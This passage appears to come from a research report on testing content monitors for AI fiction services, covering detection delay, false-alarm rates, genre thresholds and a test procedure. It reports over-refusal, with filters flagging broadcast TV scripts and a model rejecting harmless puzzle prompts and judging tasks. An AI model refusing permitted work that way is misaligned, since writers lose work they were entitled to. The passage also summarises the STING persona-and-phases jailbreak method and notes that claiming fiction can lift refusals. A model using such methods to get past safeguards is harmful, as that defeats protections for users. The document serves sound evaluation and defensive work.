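Their best detector typically raised its alarm after only 18 messages. But when An and colleagues trained a detector of the same design, nearly half its alarms came at innocuous messages and another 29% at exchanges of personal information, which also occur in ordinary chats. The usual scoring method gave credit for these premature alarms. It also misranked two detectors that An and colleagues had trained on message-level labels, giving 0.489 to a simpler model and 0.401 to one that was slower to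 raise an alarm. When only alarms at risky messages counted as correct, the simpler model scored 0.211 and the other 0.365.

For fiction, the delay should run from the onset turn. A story that turns toward a poisoning procedure at turn 40 shouldn't count against a monitor for the 39 permitted turns before it. If the alarm comes $d$ turns after onset, the penalty could be

$$\mathrm{penalty}(d) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-pd}} - 1.$$

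With $p = \ln 3 / 5 \approx 0.22$, the penalty is 0.32 after three turns, 0.5 after five and 0.8 after ten. An alarm before the onset turn would count as a false alarm, even in a story that later breaks the rules. If a story assembles dangerous instructions, an alarm after the closure turn should count as a miss.

*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) similarly suggests giving each user a separate ERDE deadline. In the contest it describes, even users labelled negative were already at some risk, so the task was to notice when a user crossed a critical point. Dark fiction is comparable, because permitted stories are often menacing from the first page.

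A single combined score can still mislead. Speed is measured only on the cases a detector catches, so a detector can look fast by catching a few obvious cases quickly. F1 includes precision, so it changes with the share of violations in the test set. The detector with 18.8% precision scored 0.217 on the smaller set and 0.062 on the full one, with almost no change in speed. Reporting recall, the false positive rate and the distribution of delays separately is more informative.

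### How quickly persistent users succeed

These measures time the monitor, but researchers can also time the attacker. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its testing program, STING, uses one model to invent an innocent-looking persona and divide a harmful task into phases. Another model plays the persona and adapts its messages when the agent refuses or falls short. Two judge models check each reply, one for refusals and the other for whether the current phase is complete. STING tries up to ten of these plans, called strategies, for ten turns each and stops at the first that completes every phase.

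Let $S$ be the number of the first successful strategy, with $S = \infty$ if none succeeds. The *discovery curve* gives the probability of success within $s$ strategies, and its sum is called *restricted mean jailbreak discovery*:

$$D(s) = \Pr(S \leq s), \qquad \mathrm{RMJD} = \sum_{s=1}^{10} D(s).$$

Suppose two systems both fail on 60% of tasks within ten strategies. One fails on all of those tasks at the first strategy, so its RMJD is $10 \times 0.6 = 6$. The other's failures rise by 6 percentage points with each strategy, so its RMJD is $0.06 + 0.12 + \dots + 0.60 = 3.3$. The ordinary success rate is 60% for both, although the second system takes an attacker much more work.

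Talokar and colleagues tested five models on 44 harmful behaviours, each worded in four ways, and also scored how much of the harmful task an agent carried out, from 0 to 100. STING raised this score compared with single prompts, from 16.0 to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 35.1 to 72.7 for Qwen3-Next, but only from 45.9 to 50.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. The score is the best over all the strategies tried, so some of the increase comes from having more attempts.

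The timing data can also be used to compare conditions. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed, and a *hazard ratio* compares this chance between two conditions. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English, so attacks in Telugu took longer to succeed. A fiction service could compare genres in the same way, to see whether persistent users reach prohibited content sooner in horror than in romance.

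STING also showed that a defense with a low false positive rate can provide very little protection. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens user messages, wrongly flagged only two harmless English prompts, but it reduced Qwen3-Next's harmful score in English by 3.8%. A system prompt about safety reduced that score by 38.9%, but also lowered the score on harmless tasks by 5.7%. The harmless tasks were single prompts, so these results don't show how either defense would affect a long permitted conversation, and none of the tests involved fiction.

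### Television scripts and interactive stories

Television scripts are useful for testing false alarms because broadcasters have already accepted them. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) ran 81 scripts from popular American shows through the moderation tool that OpenAI then offered developers. The tool flagged 69% of them, including half of those from shows rated TV-PG, which parents may consider unsuitable only for younger children. It also flagged 18.6% of the scripts that GPT-3.5 wrote from episode summaries and 17.2% of those that GPT-4 wrote.

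Length probably explains part of the difference in flag rates between real and generated scripts. In pilot tests, the real scripts averaged 11,728 words and the generated ones fewer than 600, so a real script had many more lines that could trigger a flag. The tool also gave varying results for identical text, and the researchers ran each real script through it 60 times. If one positive result was enough to flag a script, the repetition would have raised the rate for real scripts further.

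Violence caused most of the flags. Drama, animation, science fiction, horror and crime each raised a GPT-3.5 script's chance of being flagged by about 17 to 26 percentage points, after allowing for age rating and other genres. Mystery lowered it by about 8 points. An overall false positive rate would not have shown these differences.

ChatGPT could respond to a flag with an orange warning that left the reply readable or a red one that hid it, and the developer tool didn't distinguish between the two. The audit is also out of date, since OpenAI introduced a newer moderation model later in 2024.

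More recently, in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari asked current models to help design interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 repeatedly rejected four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content". Two asked for puzzles, one for a system of game rules and one for a plot to fit an existing outline.

The benchmark doesn't include a refusal rate. Claude Fable 5 has scores in 11 of the 15 original task groups, each with four prompts, so four refusals would be about 9% of those prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate for similar requests could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. Fable 5 still came second on the benchmark's main leaderboard, so a developer can't predict much from a model's writing skill about how often its filters will interrupt.

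The problem also affected judging, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused to rate two results from a puzzle task. The researchers kept the ratings from its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. A developer who uses a language model to label test stories could lose some of the dark ones this way, leaving a test set that is too easy.

Some models declined to invent missing plot details because they mistook the request for a question about an existing game, not because a safety filter blocked it. Telling them to act as a narrative designer solved the problem. Counting these replies as false alarms would lead a developer to loosen the filter when the prompt needs changing.

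### Why writers object and why platforms are cautious

Writers can object that filters reject material television has shown for years. Mahomed and colleagues ask, "what stories won't be told?" In Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024), Danaë Metaxa, one of the audit's senior authors, argues that people need to talk about subjects like self-harm, with care and nuance. She adds that excessive moderation can silence the same groups that hate speech harms. The audit's evidence for this is suggestive at best, because although summaries of episodes involving disability or mental illness scored high for violence, there were too few of these summaries to separate the tool's bias from the content of the shows.

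Unpredictable filtering is another reason to object. A novelist can work around a clear rule, but not around a filter that rejects a scene twice and then accepts it, or flags a puzzle as a cyberattack.

Platforms also have good reasons to be cautious. Sorelle Friedler, the audit's other senior author, says that without some moderation the models would produce violent and racist language. A general-purpose chatbot can't easily tell an acceptable use from a harmful one. ChatGPT was open to users from the age of 13, so flagging a script for mature audiences wasn't always a mistake. Some of the refusals in the interactive-story benchmark disappeared when the researchers stated that the content was fictitious, but anyone seeking real instructions can make the same claim.

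The two positions conflict less if each kind of content has its own threshold. OpenAI's older tool had separate thresholds, which Mahomed and colleagues inferred from its results to be about 0.62 for violence, 0.24 for sexual content involving minors and 0.01 for self-harm instructions. Raising the threshold for violence would have addressed much of the writers' complaint without weakening protection against the most serious content.

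### A test procedure

The developer should set a tolerated false positive rate for each genre before looking at recall, to avoid accepting any number of false alarms just to catch a few more drifting stories. The rate should apply to whole stories and depend on what an alarm does. At 1% per story, a writer who finishes 20 permitted stories has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. That may be tolerable if an alarm makes the model decline one passage, but not if it ends the story.

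In this invented example, the developer compares a shared threshold of 0.60 with separate thresholds that each flag 1% of permitted stories.

| Genre | False positives at 0.60 | Recall at 0.60 | Threshold for 1% false positives | Recall at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.3% | 84% | 0.52 | 88% |
| Crime | 1.0% | 86% | 0.60 | 86% |
| Horror | 7.0% | 91% | 0.78 | 64% |

The separate thresholds are fair to horror writers but miss over a third of the violations in horror. If that is unacceptable, the monitor needs a better signal, because moving the threshold to catch more violations would also cause more false alarms. For the most serious content, one strict threshold for every genre is safer, since users can mislabel their stories.

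Real traffic is a better basis for the threshold than a test set. Test sets contain far more violations than ordinary use, and their permitted stories may be easier or harder to classify than those of actual users. To allow 1% false positives in horror, the developer can score 1,000 permitted horror stories from the service and set the threshold so that ten of them exceed it. If the stories are independent, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points.

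The sample should include many writers. If a few heavy users produce most of the fiction, as in the collection that Gupta and colleagues studied, a simple random sample would mostly reflect those users' habits.

When violations are rare, the developer can estimate the false positive rate from the share of all conversations the monitor flags, without reading every story. In the example with one violation in 1,000, the monitor flags 1.29% of conversations, and its true false positive rate is 1.20%. To estimate precision, someone has to read a sample of the flagged stories. Asking writers for permission first would avoid repeating the dispute over staff reading private stories on AI Dungeon.

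**3. Measure recall and delay at the chosen thresholds.** Real traffic contains too few violations for this, so the developer needs a test set with labelled onset and closure turns, and with benign twins to check that the monitor isn't reacting to the subject alone. Suppose the set includes 100 stories that assemble dangerous instructions:

| When the first alarm came | Stories |
|---|---|
| Before the onset turn | 8 |
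| From the onset turn to three turns later | 40 |
| Later, but no later than the closure turn | 27 |
| After the closure turn | 10 |
| Never | 15 |

Ordinary recall would be 85%, but only 67 alarms came at a useful time. Reporting the whole distribution also shows the 15 misses, which a median delay would leave out.

A combined score isn't enough to choose the alarm threshold. Vogt and colleagues used a sliding window of 50 messages and raised an alarm when enough of the last ten windows looked suspicious. Increasing the required number of suspicious windows, called the skepticism setting, raised precision but lowered recall and speed. For two of their three detectors, latency-weighted F1 hardly changed between settings of three and seven, so the choice depended on whether false alarms were worse than missed or late detections.

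**4. Testing should include users who adapt.** Testers should be free to edit earlier turns, regenerate replies, change genre and start again after an alarm. The developer can then plot a discovery curve like STING's, counting each new route as one attempt. Some testers should begin with a long harmless stretch. Vogt and colleagues warn that a system invites this tactic if it declares an ongoing chat safe and stops checking.

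Honest writers also adapt to the monitor, so another group should try to finish permitted scenes that it has wrongly flagged, while the developer counts how many rewrites each scene takes. If persistent attackers get through in three attempts and novelists need five, the monitor mainly burdens novelists.

The developer should repeat the tests whenever the writing model or the monitor changes, because the old thresholds may no longer hold. A new writing model may describe the same scene in different words, and a new monitor may score the same words differently. Running the old and new versions several times each on the same stories separates a lasting change from random variation. People should first read the stories on which the versions disagree. If the content rules change, the stories also need new labels. Even without a deliberate change, the developer should recalibrate regularly, because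 users' language and favourite genres shift over time.
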